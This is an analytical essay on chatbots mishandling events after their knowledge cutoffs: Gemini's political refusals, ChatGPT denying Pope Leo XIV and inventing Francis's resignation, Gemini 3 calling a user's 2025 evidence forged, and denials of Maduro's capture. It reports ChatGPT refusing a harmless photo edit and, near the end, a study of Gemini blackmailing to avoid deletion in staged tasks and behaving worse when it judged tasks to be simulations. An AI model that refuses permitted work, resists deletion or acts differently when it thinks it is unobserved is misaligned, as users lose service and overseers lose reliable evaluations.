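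In June 2024, *Google and Microsoft AI and political elections* (Miles, 2024) quoted a report that neither Gemini nor Microsoft's Copilot would confirm that Biden had won the 2020 election. The refusals were by design and not caused by a knowledge cutoff, since every current model's training data covered the election at length. Miles tried Copilot and got the correct result, with the electoral votes. In July, Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt* reported that Gemini had declined such questions under the same policy.

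On the day of the 2025 inauguration, Gemini refused to give the event's date, time or place. It replied that it couldn't help with "elections and political figures right now" and suggested Google Search. ChatGPT and Grok both answered. *Google AI Undermines Trump’s Inauguration in Latest Act of Defiance* (2025) made this comparison in NewsBusters, which is published by the Media Research Center, a conservative campaign group. The group's vice president, Dan Schneider, accused Google of "maliciously" withholding information favorable to Trump. The quoted refusals are credible because they match Google's announced policy. That policy had also covered Biden while he was president, so the alleged motive is not credible.

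Refusing political questions did not prevent all of Gemini's errors either. In March 2025, TechCrunch's *Google still limits how Gemini answers political questions* (2025) found that Gemini still avoided such questions, and that when it did answer, it initially gave outdated information about the president and vice president. Google attributed the errors to confusion over Trump's nonconsecutive terms. That is a reasonable explanation for the error about Trump, since four years of articles had correctly called him a former president, but not for the one about Vance, who had never been vice president before.

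*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude had all begun answering questions about the midterm elections by September 2026. It also cites a study in which nearly a third of the chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. Google's earlier caution had a downside, but it was a response to a real problem.

Later that month, a government chatbot also refused at times to say who won the 2020 election. The Trump administration launched the chatbot, which runs on Gemini and Grok, on America.gov on September 29. Raw Story's *Trump's ‘woke’ government chatbot sparks mockery hours after launch for 'betraying' him* (2026) reported that it called the sitting president "former President Donald J. Trump," which looks like an outdated answer from when he was out of office. The chatbot also correctly named Biden as the 2020 winner, contradicting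 Trump. When Lotz asked the same question the next morning for *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (2026), the chatbot said it did not provide "political commentary, including election results." It still named Biden when a colleague in Arkansas asked, and it gave Lotz the same answer by the time the article appeared.

Without seeing the chatbot's instructions, outsiders cannot tell whether the White House ordered this or something else caused it. Rumman Chowdhury of the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation told Lotz that the chatbot's restrictions could be steering it toward the president's views, but allowed that chance might be the cause. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, pointed out that a question on the border of what a model treats as "too political" may be classified either way at random. Gemini and Grok may also handle such a question differently, and the site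 stores some answers for up to two hours.

On October 28, days before the midterms, *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (Katz, 2026) found that AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google's search engine, sent users to the National Archives and the Federal Election Commission instead of naming the winner. The separate Gemini app said Biden had won and gave the vote totals. *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026) reported that AI Mode would say Trump had won in 2016, and that it named Biden for journalists who connected through other countries. By that evening, it was naming Biden in the United States too.

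A Google spokesperson said that AI Mode checks its election answers against news coverage or Associated Press results for recent races and against historical records for older ones, and that there had been a "technical gap" for 2020. Molloy's best guess was that the check had failed and the software had fallen back on a referral. This would explain why questions about 2016 and 2024 worked, but not why the answer depended on the user's country. Some people suspected a political motive, as they had in January 2025. NewsBusters had then taken Gemini's refusals for hostility to Trump, but this time the suspicion was that Google's chatbot favored him. The news site Mediaite, as Molloy notes, opened its story by wondering whether the chatbot wanted a job in his administration.

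## Why did chatbots say that Pope Leo XIV did not exist?

On May 8, 2025, Catholic cardinals elected Robert Francis Prevost to succeed Pope Francis, who had died on April 21. Prevost, the first American pope, took the name Leo XIV. Although nobody disputed the result and no company had announced limits on questions about it, as Google had for American elections, chatbots got it wrong for months. In late May and early June, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini were telling European broadcasters that the pope was Francis, according to The Standard's *AI not a reliable source of news EU media study says*. By autumn, some chatbots were denying that Leo existed.

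### The October test

In National Catholic Register's *Leo XIV Is the Pope. Apparently, No One Told AI* (2025), the journalist Jonah McKeown describes asking ChatGPT about Leo on October 31, 2025. It replied that "there has never been a Pope Leo XIV" and suggested that there was some confusion over the name. A colleague of McKeown's at the Catholic broadcaster EWTN was looking for information about Opus Dei, a Catholic organization, and noticed that ChatGPT referred to Francis as if he were still pope. When the colleague wrote that the current pope was Leo XIV, ChatGPT answered, "Pope Leo XIV does not exist." It stated that Francis was still pope in October 2025 and that there had been no resignation, papal death or conclave (the meeting at which cardinals elect a pope) since he took office in 2013.

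ChatGPT then explained the user's belief by suggesting that whoever had mentioned Leo XIV was joking or describing a fictional scenario, was confusing a rumor or prophecy with fact, or was "genuinely misinformed."

This accusation of fabrication had less excuse than the ones about shootings. An assassination is improbable on any given day, but a change of pope was not very improbable over the period that ChatGPT knew nothing about. Francis was 87 in June 2024, which ChatGPT later gave as the end of its knowledge. By ordinary life tables, a man of that age has roughly a one-in-six chance of dying within sixteen months. Before the user said anything, then, the odds of a new pope were about 1 to 5. People also seldom invent a pope in the middle of a question about Opus Dei. If users are, say, 20 times as likely to mention a new pope when there is one as when there isn't, the odds become

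(1 / 5) × 20 = 4 to 1

in the user's favor. Even the number fitted. ChatGPT's data included Leo XIII, who died in 1903, and the next Leo could only be the fourteenth.

Claude and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek also denied Leo's existence that day, while Gemini and Perplexity immediately gave information about him. National Catholic Register gives January 2025 as Claude's cutoff and "early 2024" as DeepSeek's, so neither had anything about Leo in its training data. Gemini and Perplexity probably ran searches. A few queries on one day aren't enough to rank the products, especially since McKeown found ChatGPT "hit or miss," with some users getting the right answer to the same question.

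ChatGPT acknowledged that Leo existed once McKeown told it to look him up online. When McKeown asked why it had denied this, it replied that it had first relied on built-in knowledge ending in June 2024 and had then used live web search, so "the difference comes down to timing." A chatbot's account of its own error is weak evidence, but the date is plausible. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a January 2025 update extended the training data of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, to June 2024. The cutoff explains why ChatGPT lacked the information, but not why it stated flatly that no conclave had met.

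### A release date is not a cutoff

McKeown blamed ChatGPT's older model and wrote that paying customers could "rest assured" that their model, GPT-5, had information about Leo because OpenAI had launched it after his election.

A model released after Leo's election did not necessarily have a record of it. OpenAI's *GPT-5* page lists a cutoff of September 2024, more than seven months before the election. A release date only sets an upper limit on the cutoff, since a company cannot train a model on text that doesn't exist yet. A model released in April 2025 could not have had a record of the election, but for one released in August 2025, the only way to find out is to look up the cutoff.

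The table gives the dates for four of OpenAI's models, using also its *GPT-5 mini* and *GPT-5.2* pages and the announcement *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025).

| Model | Release | Knowledge cutoff | Could its training data include Leo's election? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, updated version | January 29, 2025 | June 2024 | No |
| GPT-5 mini | August 7, 2025 | End of May 2024 | No |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | September 30, 2024 | No |
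| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | August 31, 2025 | Yes |

GPT-5 mini came out six months after the updated GPT-4o, but its training data ends slightly earlier. GPT-5.1 had the same cutoff as GPT-5, according to OODA Loop's *GPT-5.2 and Useful Patterns for Building HTML Tools*. The GPT-5 line therefore had no record of Leo in its training data until GPT-5.2, which came out seven months after his election.

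These dates for the GPT-5 models describe the versions that OpenAI offers to developers, whereas GPT-5 in ChatGPT combined several models, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) explains. The ChatGPT versions could have had more recent data, but a gap of more than seven months would be odd for models released on the same day.

The article was also mistaken about who had GPT-5. BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* (2025) reports that free accounts had it too, though at launch they were limited to ten messages every five hours before being switched to GPT-5 mini. The colleague who read that Leo "does not exist" may therefore have been using one of the newer models that McKeown thought were safe. Switching between the two models also can't explain why only some answers were right, because neither had any training data about Leo. Users who got the right answer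 most likely got it from a web search.

### The invented resignation

Another EWTN employee got a stranger reply after telling ChatGPT that people were accusing it of saying Francis wasn't dead. It answered, "Pope Francis is alive, but he resigned from the papacy earlier this year," and gave his health as the reason. It added that the cardinals had then elected Prevost as Leo XIV on May 8, 2025, and that Francis was living quietly in the Vatican's Mater Ecclesiae Monastery and occasionally appearing at ceremonies. ChatGPT had the new pope's name and election date right but invented Francis's resignation and retirement.

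ChatGPT seems to have attributed to Francis the retirement of his predecessor, Benedict XVI. Its invented account closely matches Benedict's life. Benedict resigned in 2013, citing failing strength, moved into the Mater Ecclesiae Monastery and attended a few ceremonies in the years that followed.

It also had a logical reason to need a resignation. A new pope can take office only after the previous one has died or resigned. ChatGPT stated this rule in the conversation about Opus Dei, and both of its replies obey it:

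- Francis has neither died nor resigned, so there is no new pope.
- There is a new pope and Francis has not died, so Francis has resigned.

Both arguments are valid, but they share the false premise that Francis was alive. In the second conversation, ChatGPT had up-to-date information about Leo, probably from a web search or other text it had received, because training data that ended in 2024 could not have included the exact date of his election. ChatGPT correctly identified the new pope but still treated Francis as alive, and it made up a resignation to explain how both could be true.

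Researchers had described this weakness two years earlier in work on knowledge editing, which means changing individual facts stored in a model. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) pointed out that changing one fact requires changes to related facts, called "ripple effects," and found that the leading editing methods often failed to make them. Putting the new fact into the prompt worked best. A web search also adds new facts to the prompt, so if ChatGPT did search, it failed even with the better method.

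*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models fail even when given the new facts. A typical question was where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born. The researchers broke each question into the facts needed to answer it, tested the model on each fact separately, then supplied the ones it lacked and asked the full question. GPT-4.1 mini, which had become a fallback for free ChatGPT users in May 2025, answered 49.8% of 500 such questions correctly without help and 93.7% with the missing facts. But its reasoning was faithful to all the necessary facts in only 71.5% of cases.

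The gap arises partly because a model can be right by luck. It may start from the wrong prime minister, whose spouse happens to have been born in the same place as the right one's. The gap also means that questions with short answers can hide the problem. If the EWTN employee had asked only for the pope's name, ChatGPT would probably have answered "Leo XIV," and nobody would have discovered that it still treated Francis as alive.

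Feng and colleagues also found that one early mistake often led to others. Depending on the type of question, the models first went wrong on 7.9% to 14.6% of the facts, and a further 7.6% to 32.2% failed after an earlier mistake. ChatGPT's story about Francis grew in a similar way. Its claim that he was alive led it to claim that he had resigned, and then to say where he was living.

The reply that Leo "does not exist" better fits a finding in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025). When models had to combine new information in the prompt with what they had learned in training, they often used only what they had learned in training. In the Opus Dei conversation, the user supplied the new fact and ChatGPT discarded it.

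If a model learns only that Leo is now pope, it is not obvious what it should conclude about Francis. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) relates such questions to belief revision, the branch of philosophy that studies how a rational thinker should respond to new information. One open problem it lists is that some edits have many unknown consequences. Leo's election implies that Francis left office, but not how. Death was the better guess, because Francis was 88 and Benedict had been the first pope to resign in almost 600 years. Resignation was not an absurd guess, since the press had often speculated that Francis might step down because of his health. But ChatGPT presented it as a fact and added details it had no evidence for. Almost any news report of Leo's election would have mentioned that Francis had died.

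### When the user was asking about something else

An Irish Times columnist got the same denial in February 2026 while trying to edit a photograph. *My AI chatbot tried to gaslight me* describes asking ChatGPT to replace a man in it with the pope, as a joke present for a devout relative. ChatGPT inserted a pope who was not Leo. When the columnist pointed this out, ChatGPT agreed, but added in bold type that there was no Pope Leo XIV and offered Leo XIII instead.

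The columnist replied that Leo XIV was the current pope. ChatGPT wrote, "I need to correct that gently but clearly," and repeated that the pope was Francis. When the columnist wrote in capital letters that Francis was dead, ChatGPT replied that, according to "verified real-world history," he had not died in 2025. It added that it would not "present false real-world facts as if they were real."

Here ChatGPT refused a harmless request because it applied a rule against presenting falsehoods as fact to a true statement. The rule is sensible for a program that makes realistic pictures, but nothing in the quoted replies suggests that ChatGPT had verified anything.

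This happened about two months after the release of GPT-5.2, whose training data covers Leo's election. The column doesn't specify which version of ChatGPT replied. It may have been an older one, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 stayed in ChatGPT until February 13 and GPT-5.2 had no mini version at its release. But GPT-5.2 could also have made the mistake, because its training data covers less than four months of Leo's papacy, compared with twelve years of news articles about Francis as pope.

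The type of request may also have contributed. Neither a photo edit nor a question about Opus Dei looks like a question about the news, so there was little in either to prompt a search. The pope's identity was only a background detail, and ChatGPT filled it in from its training data.

Leo has described a similar experience. At a lunch with Spain's bishops in Madrid on June 8, 2026, he said he had asked an AI what the pope should say to them, and its answer began, "Pope Francis would say." Leo objected, "I think there is another Pope," and it replied, "Ah, that's right, now it's Pope Leo." Yago de la Cierva, who was organizing the papal visit, retold the story this way in National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV Jokes in Spain* (2026). *Pope Leo jokes AI still thinks Francis is pope* (Guzik, 2026) gives almost the same words from a source close to the bishops' conference.

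The two reports make it very likely that Leo told the story. The story doesn't count as a case here because it is a joke retold by others, without a transcript or the chatbot's name. If the exchange went as described, the chatbot gave an outdated answer and corrected it after a single remark. Leo had mentioned only "another Pope," so his name must have come from the chatbot's training data, a search or some other text it received. By June 2026 a model could easily have had Leo's election in its training data and still have begun with Francis, because most of its training text about "the pope" dated from before the election.

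## Why did Google's AI insist that it was still 2024?

Two Google products got the year wrong in 2025. In May, the AI summaries in Google's search engine said that it was not yet 2025. In November, the company's new Gemini 3 model made a similar claim to the researcher Andrej Karpathy and accused him of forging the evidence that it was wrong. The two errors probably had different causes, because the summaries were built on a search engine, while Gemini 3 had no search tool during that conversation.

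### A search engine with the wrong year

AI Overviews are short answers that a version of Gemini writes and Google displays above its search results. In late May 2025, a Reddit user asked Google whether it was 2025, and the AI Overview answered that it was 2024. The answer gave the correct day and month, according to Android Authority (2025). Futurism's *What Year Is It?* (2025) quotes the reply "No, it is not 2025" and some of the mockery that followed.

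The correct day and month must have come from outside the model, either from Google's software or from a web page. If the software supplied a full date, the model kept the day and month but replaced the year with one that was more common in its training data. If the date came from web pages, some of those pages may have been old. A 2024 article about how many weeks remain until 2025 was correct when it was written, but a search engine can still fetch it a year later. The AI's summary can therefore be out of date even when it is based on a search.

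The answers also varied. Search Engine Land (2025) tried several such questions on May 29, a Thursday. "Is it Friday" got a correct AI Overview, while "is it Wednesday" and "is it Thursday" got none. According to one AI Overview, which the marketing executive Lily Ray had posted on LinkedIn, it both was and wasn't 2025. Another gave the year as 2024 and cited "a calendar". Yet when asked whether it was Monday, Google displayed the full date, May 29, 2025, without an AI Overview. Google's search software therefore had the right year, but the model behind the AI Overviews either did not receive it or did not use it.

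Google fixed the error on May 29 but did not name a cause in its statement. Android Authority added a note to its article saying that AI Overviews now gave the correct year. After the fix, TechRadar's *Google AI Overview thinks it's still 2024, sometimes* (2025) got mostly correct answers but still some wrong ones. A correct one began, "Yes, according to the provided information," which TechRadar took as a sign that someone had patched the answer by hand. Google may have added the date to the text that the model receives. But models often refer to their prompts in this way, so the wording could also mean that the date had been there all along. Old web pages, if they were still among the sources, could explain the occasional wrong answers after the fix.

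The AI Overview gave an outdated answer and contradicted people by telling them it was not 2025, but it did not accuse anyone of a hoax. Few people were probably misled about the year itself, since they could check it on their screens. But the feature also answers questions that depend on the year without mentioning it, such as whether a tax rule is still in force, and users are less likely to notice a wrong year there. AI Overviews had 2 billion users a month by November 2025, according to *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025).

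### Karpathy's argument with Gemini 3

That announcement appeared on November 18, the day Google released Gemini 3. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had early access and tried the model a day earlier. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reproduces the X post in which he described the result.

When Karpathy told the model that it was 2025, it kept producing reasons why he must be trying to trick it or "playing some elaborate joke on it." He gave it articles and images from 2025, and it called them all fake. It accused him of using generative AI "to defeat its challenges," which suggests that it had been demanding proof. It argued that real Wikipedia entries were AI-generated and explained what the "dead giveaways" were. When he gave it Google Image Search results, it cited tiny details in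 the thumbnails as evidence that AI had made those too.

Karpathy later realized that he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and reversed its position. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (2025) quotes the reply from a screenshot he posted, which included "You were right about everything" and "My internal clock was wrong." The model accepted the articles and images it had called fake, explained that its training data ended in 2024, and apologized "for gaslighting you."

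The screenshot shows the model reversing itself, but the earlier accusations are known mostly from Karpathy's summary, which includes only a few of the model's own words. His account is credible, since he had no obvious wish to embarrass Google and called Gemini 3 "clearly a tier 1 LLM" in another post about the same early access. The model's apology also makes little sense unless it had accused him of something. But he did not say which details the model had listed as giveaways, so nobody else can check its claims.

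The material was real, so the details, whatever they were, were not signs of forgery. Thumbnails are small, compressed copies of pictures, and compression can smudge faces and lettering in ways that resemble the flaws of AI-made images. The model may also have been staying consistent with its earlier statement that the evidence was fake, as may have happened with Grok's "meme video."

Each new item should have made it less believable that Karpathy was forging the evidence. To win an argument about the date, he would have had to fabricate news articles, encyclopedia entries and a page of image results that all agreed with one another, whereas he only had to copy them if it really was 2025.

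A web search settled the matter, even though the search results must have contained much the same information as the articles. A model has some reason to trust a search tool more than a user's text, because a user can paste in anything but ordinarily can't choose what the tool returns. The model therefore had reason to ask for confirmation, or to say that it couldn't check the date, but not to call a particular Wikipedia entry a fake.

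Karpathy guessed that Google had given him an earlier version of the model "with a stale system prompt." If that prompt contained an old date, the model was following text that Google had supplied. The model's output attributed the error to its training data, but that explanation is weak evidence, as ChatGPT's was in the case of Pope Leo. A stale prompt could explain this conversation, but not why Gemini 3 Pro still treated the date as doubtful three months later, when its prompt stated the date correctly.

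### Why the year could not have been 2024

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025. Because its training data runs into 2025, the finished model did not exist in 2024, so it was wrong whenever it told anyone that the year was 2024. The public first got access on November 18, 2025, more than nine months after the cutoff.

Any fixed guess at the year would have been wrong for part of the time the model was available. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro* page lists March 26, 2026, as the discontinuation date for the preview version. Counting the first and last days, that version was available for 44 days of 2025 and 85 days of 2026. A model that always answered "2024" would have been wrong on all 129 days, and one that always answered "2025" would have been right on about a third of them.

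This makes the error different from a denial that Charlie Kirk had been shot. A model without news from September 2025 cannot work out whether a particular person is dead, but it can work out that the year is not 2024 if it knows when its training data ends and that companies release models months after that. Articles about earlier models would have covered the release delay at length. The training text could not have included the new model's cutoff, because people wrote it before the model existed, so Google would have had to supply the cutoff later in training or in the prompt.

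Gemini 3 told Karpathy that its data ended in 2024, slightly earlier than the date on its model card, probably because training data contains little about the last weeks before a cutoff. Even if its data had ended in 2024, 2025 would have been the better guess, because a model whose data ends in late 2024 will be used mostly or entirely in later years, and Karpathy was telling it that the year was 2025.

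Gemini 3 Pro was also unusually bad at admitting that it didn't know something. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, it answered 53% of the questions correctly, a large improvement on the previous best. But when it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time instead of declining to answer. That rate was 51% for GPT-5.1 and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. The test does not cover the current date, but a model that so rarely declines to answer is likely to name a year when it should say that it can't tell.

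### Real news read as a simulation

With search on, Gemini 3 Pro's answers improved, but its reasoning did not always improve. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a blog post by someone who used the model at work, quotes passages from the reasoning that Gemini displayed alongside its answers to four questions. One passage gives the date in the prompt as February 12, 2026.

| Question | How the reasoning treated real information |
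|---|---|
| Who leads the Department of War? | News reports from 2026 suggested an "alternate reality or satire" |
| Which large language models are at the frontier? | GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both real, were "speculative" models in fictional projections |
| Can you tell me about the vice president hosting *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House? | The search results were "almost certainly simulated," and the question was probably a test |
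| What are the most surprising events of 2026 so far? | The user wanted predictions or a fictional setting, or a "testing mode" was active |

According to the post, the answers were nearly always reasonable. To the first question, Gemini correctly replied that Pete Hegseth led the department. Someone who read only that reply could not have known that Gemini's reasoning had dismissed the news behind it as possible satire.

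A knowledge cutoff of January 2025 explains the errors about the Department of War, which got that name in September 2025, and GPT-5.2, which came out that December. But in its reasoning about the Kirk show, the model also treated Donald Trump's election victory and JD Vance's vice presidency as part of a "counterfactual scenario." Trump won in November 2024, so the training data should have included the result. It presumably did, but far more of the text would have described Joe Biden as president.

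The same passage mentions the date in the prompt and counts it as support for the idea of a test. That gets the logic backward. Every real conversation with a released model takes place after its cutoff. Suppose that the prompt always states the true date in a real conversation, and may state any date in a test. Then

P(post-cutoff date | real conversation) / P(post-cutoff date | test) = 1 / P(post-cutoff date | test) ≥ 1.

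The ratio cannot fall below 1, because no probability exceeds 1. A date after the cutoff can therefore raise the odds that the conversation is real or leave them unchanged, but it can never be evidence that the conversation is a test.

Four questions from one user are a small sample, and the user chose them to illustrate a complaint. Still, the examples carry some weight because the first question the user thought of for the post produced the behavior, and a commenter reported often seeing similar reasoning. Nobody counted the questions that Gemini handled without such doubts, so the passages don't show how often the doubts occur. Gemini also displays a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. The passages do show that search is not a complete remedy, since the doubts arose even though the search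 had returned accurate results and, in at least one case, the prompt contained the right date.

The doubt could easily have spoiled the answer to the question about surprising events. The reasoning ended with the assumption that the user wanted a forecast "framed as 'current news,'" and a plan to fill it partly with scheduled events. An answer written to that plan might report a canceled summit or product launch as having taken place.

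Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* describes a related weakness. It warns developers that the model may go back to its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by stating that crabs are fictional. The training data is right about crabs, but the true statement "GPT-5.2 exists" also conflicts with it. A model that treats every such conflict as a hypothetical will treat real news that way too.

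Telling a model the date may also change less inside it than it appears to. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, Stanford University, 2026) compares two ways of finding out which year a model treats as the present. One is to ask it, and the other is to give it the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there," and see whether it is more likely to continue in the past tense or in the present or future. The model's implicit present is the first year for which the past tense is no longer more likely. In 13 models that had not yet been trained for conversation, this year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data.

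The researchers then put a current year in the system prompt, trying every year from 1900 to 2250. A small open-weight model they had trained with such prompts named the stated year in 94.6% of the 351 cases, but its implicit present matched that year in only six (1.7%). Larger models did not reliably do better. Among Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, the 12-billion-parameter model named the stated year 98.6% of the time, but the 27-billion-parameter model did so only 29.6% of the time.

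These figures exaggerate the difficulty for ordinary use, because almost all of the 351 years were absurd. The small model's implicit present always stayed between 2019 and 2030, and when the prompt stated 2029, it moved to exactly 2029. Gemini 3 needed a shift of only a year or two. The study did not test Gemini 3, and choosing a verb tense is much simpler than accepting a news report. But the study does show that a model can name the right year when asked and still write as though it were a different year. The February passages look similar, because the prompt gave the correct date but the reasoning treated that year's events as fiction.

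In other settings, Gemini has been right to suspect that a situation was artificial. Google DeepMind's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* reports 560 runs of the model on staged tasks that did not involve the date. In one task, the model played an office AI that could avoid deletion by blackmailing an executive. In its reasoning, Gemini often correctly identified the tasks as contrived. It behaved unethically less often than it did overall when it believed a task was a safety test or a trap, but more often when it believed the task was a puzzle or a simulation without consequences.

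The researchers had no direct evidence that the suspicion caused the behavior. If it did, mistaking the present for a simulation could do more harm than the mostly correct answers of February suggest. Treating the news as hypothetical does little harm when an assistant is answering a question about the Department of War, but an assistant that manages someone's email or bank account could do real damage if it took a date in 2026 as a sign that its actions would have no consequences.

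## Why did ChatGPT and Perplexity deny the capture of Nicolás Maduro?

Most of these denials became public because someone posted a strange reply. The case of Nicolás Maduro's capture is the closest to a controlled comparison, because one journalist asked several chatbots about it on the same day.

President Trump announced the capture on the morning of January 3, 2026, according to *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, a fact-check by the European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight. That day Brian Barrett, the executive editor of *Wired*, asked ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude and Google's Gemini about the event. Only ChatGPT and Perplexity answered incorrectly. Marcus, whom Barrett interviewed for his *Wired* article, quotes both replies.

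ChatGPT told Barrett "That didn't happen" and said that the United States had not invaded Venezuela or captured Maduro. It blamed the "confusion" on "sensational headlines," "social media misinformation" and people mistaking "sanctions, charges, or rhetoric" for military action. The last explanation is the most persuasive, because the United States had imposed sanctions on Maduro's government and charged him with crimes before ChatGPT's cutoff. The capture came after the cutoff, and ChatGPT used those earlier facts to dismiss reports of it.

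Perplexity replied that the premise of the question was "not supported by credible reporting or official records." This was false about both the press and Venezuela, since major news organizations had already reported the capture and the U.S. president had announced it. The reply also denied the invasion, with no date attached, so CJR is too generous in calling it "technically accurate." CJR does so because the reply describes Maduro as president only "as of late 2025," but that date qualifies only the statement about who was president.

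### The cutoffs do not explain who failed

*Wired* blamed the models' knowledge cutoffs. According to CJR, the version of ChatGPT that *Wired* used had a cutoff of September 2024, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Chat* page lists the same month for the GPT-5.1 model in ChatGPT. But Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that free users had been getting the newer GPT-5.2 Instant by default since a December 11 update. Both could be right, because OpenAI was introducing GPT-5.2 gradually, starting with paid plans, and some people may still have had the older model three weeks later.

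It is also uncertain which Claude and Gemini models gave the answers. The table lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as plausible guesses, with dates from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Flash* pages.

| Product | Possible model | Knowledge cutoff | Gap before the raid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-5.1 | September 30, 2024 | 15 months | Denied the capture |
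| ChatGPT | GPT-5.2 | August 31, 2025 | 4 months | Denied the capture |
| Perplexity | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Denied the capture |
| Claude | Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 (some data to July 2025) | 11 months (5 months) | Did not fail |
| Gemini | Gemini 3 Flash | January 2025 | 11 months | Did not fail |

No model's training data could have included the raid, so this cannot explain why ChatGPT and Perplexity failed while Claude and Gemini did not. The time between the end of a model's training data and the raid doesn't explain it either, since ChatGPT, if Barrett was using GPT-5.2, had the most recent data in the table. Marcus told Barrett that language models on their own are "inevitably stuck in the past," which is true, but equally true of the models behind Claude and Gemini.

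Perplexity's phrase "as of late 2025" suggests that its failure differed from ChatGPT's, because that date is later than any cutoff in the table. The model may have taken the current date from its prompt and guessed. But Perplexity is a search engine, so it may have fetched pages from the last weeks of 2025 that correctly called Maduro president. In that case, it either didn't find the morning's reports or didn't use them.

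### Perplexity's explanation

A Perplexity spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told *Wired* that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud." According to CJR, this means something in the question's wording or context led the system to use less computing power on it, so the answer could have come from outdated data. Perplexity, however, advertises content "sourced from the Web in real time."

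It isn't clear what the system flagged as fraudulent. Online services commonly check for requests sent by a program rather than a person, and such a filter would have responded to Barrett's connection or account, whatever the question was about. Alternatively, the filter may have responded to the question's wording, because a claim that American troops had seized a foreign president looked like a hoax. In that case, the filter would have made the same mistake as the chatbots, treating surprising news as false, before a model had tried to answer.

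Dwyer's account is believable because it is specific and embarrasses the company, since it means Perplexity can give a customer a worse answer on mere suspicion without telling them. But nobody outside the company can check it, and it explains only part of the reply. Fewer resources could account for old information about who was president. They don't explain why the reply blamed misinformation instead of stating that the model had no recent news, which a cheap model can do as easily as an expensive one.

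### Did ChatGPT fail to search?

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's search feature, it said ChatGPT "will choose to search the web based on what you ask." The Tow Center's researchers got a correct answer when they repeated the query on January 5, and inferred that ChatGPT had failed to search when it should have on January 3. But the answers may have differed for other reasons. More had been published by January 5, OpenAI could have intervened, and the researchers may have reached a different model from the one Barrett used, since companies can switch users between models.

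*Coordinated Information Dissemination on Telegram and Reddit During Political Turbulence* (2026), which tracked global news channels on Telegram, found a surge in messages about Venezuela beginning on January 3. The EBU's fact-checkers found that several early viral photographs of Maduro under guard were forgeries, some of them made with Google's AI tools. A chatbot's search could have returned a headline like theirs about AI-generated photos of the capture, and the chatbot could have wrongly summarized it as a report that the capture was fake.

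Missing coverage is a weak explanation for ChatGPT's denial. Claude and Gemini had only the same morning's news to work with, and they did not fail in Barrett's test. Marcus also points out that accurate reports already existed when Barrett asked. OpenAI's search engine might have been slower than Google's to pick them up, but the story was leading the news around the world, so finding nothing would itself have been a remarkable failure.

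Marcus could not reproduce the mistake a couple of hours later and thought that OpenAI had already patched it. That is harder to rule out, because the company could have quickly added a sentence to the system prompt or forced a search whenever a user mentioned Maduro. Marcus also claims that AI companies employ "massive numbers of humans" to make such repairs in secret. The only evidence he offers is that the answer changed, which would also have happened if ChatGPT searched for some users and not for others.

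Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro's Capture* (2026), published on January 5, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity with a series of questions, beginning with "Has Donald Trump captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro?" Gemini, Grok and Perplexity said yes and cited several sources. ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts but treated the reports as speculative. When then asked whether the capture would lead to an American takeover of Venezuela, ChatGPT answered "Not yet in the strict sense," which presupposes that the capture had happened. On the next question, about Venezuela's oil, all four chatbots said the United States was interested in it.

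The writer then asked whether Trump's action was legal under international law. The other chatbots discussed the United Nations Charter and national sovereignty, but ChatGPT answered that "Donald Trump is not the sitting US president" and that the event was fictitious.

With accounts from January 3, January 5 and later, ChatGPT's answers form an irregular series.

| When | Who asked | What ChatGPT did |
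|---|---|---|
| January 3 | Barrett | Denied the capture |
| January 3, a couple of hours later | Marcus | No longer made the mistake |
| By January 5 | Republic World | Called the reports speculative, then accepted the capture, then called it fictitious |
| January 5 | Tow Center | Searched and answered correctly |
| April | In That Howling Infinite | Denied the capture repeatedly |

The simplest explanation for the whole series of answers is that ChatGPT decides afresh for each message whether to search. Growing coverage, or a patch that gave the model information about the capture, would have moved the answers only from wrong to right. But ChatGPT called the event fictitious in a test published two days later and was denying it again in April. A narrower patch could fit, such as one that forced a search only for questions close to Barrett's, but that would require a hidden intervention.

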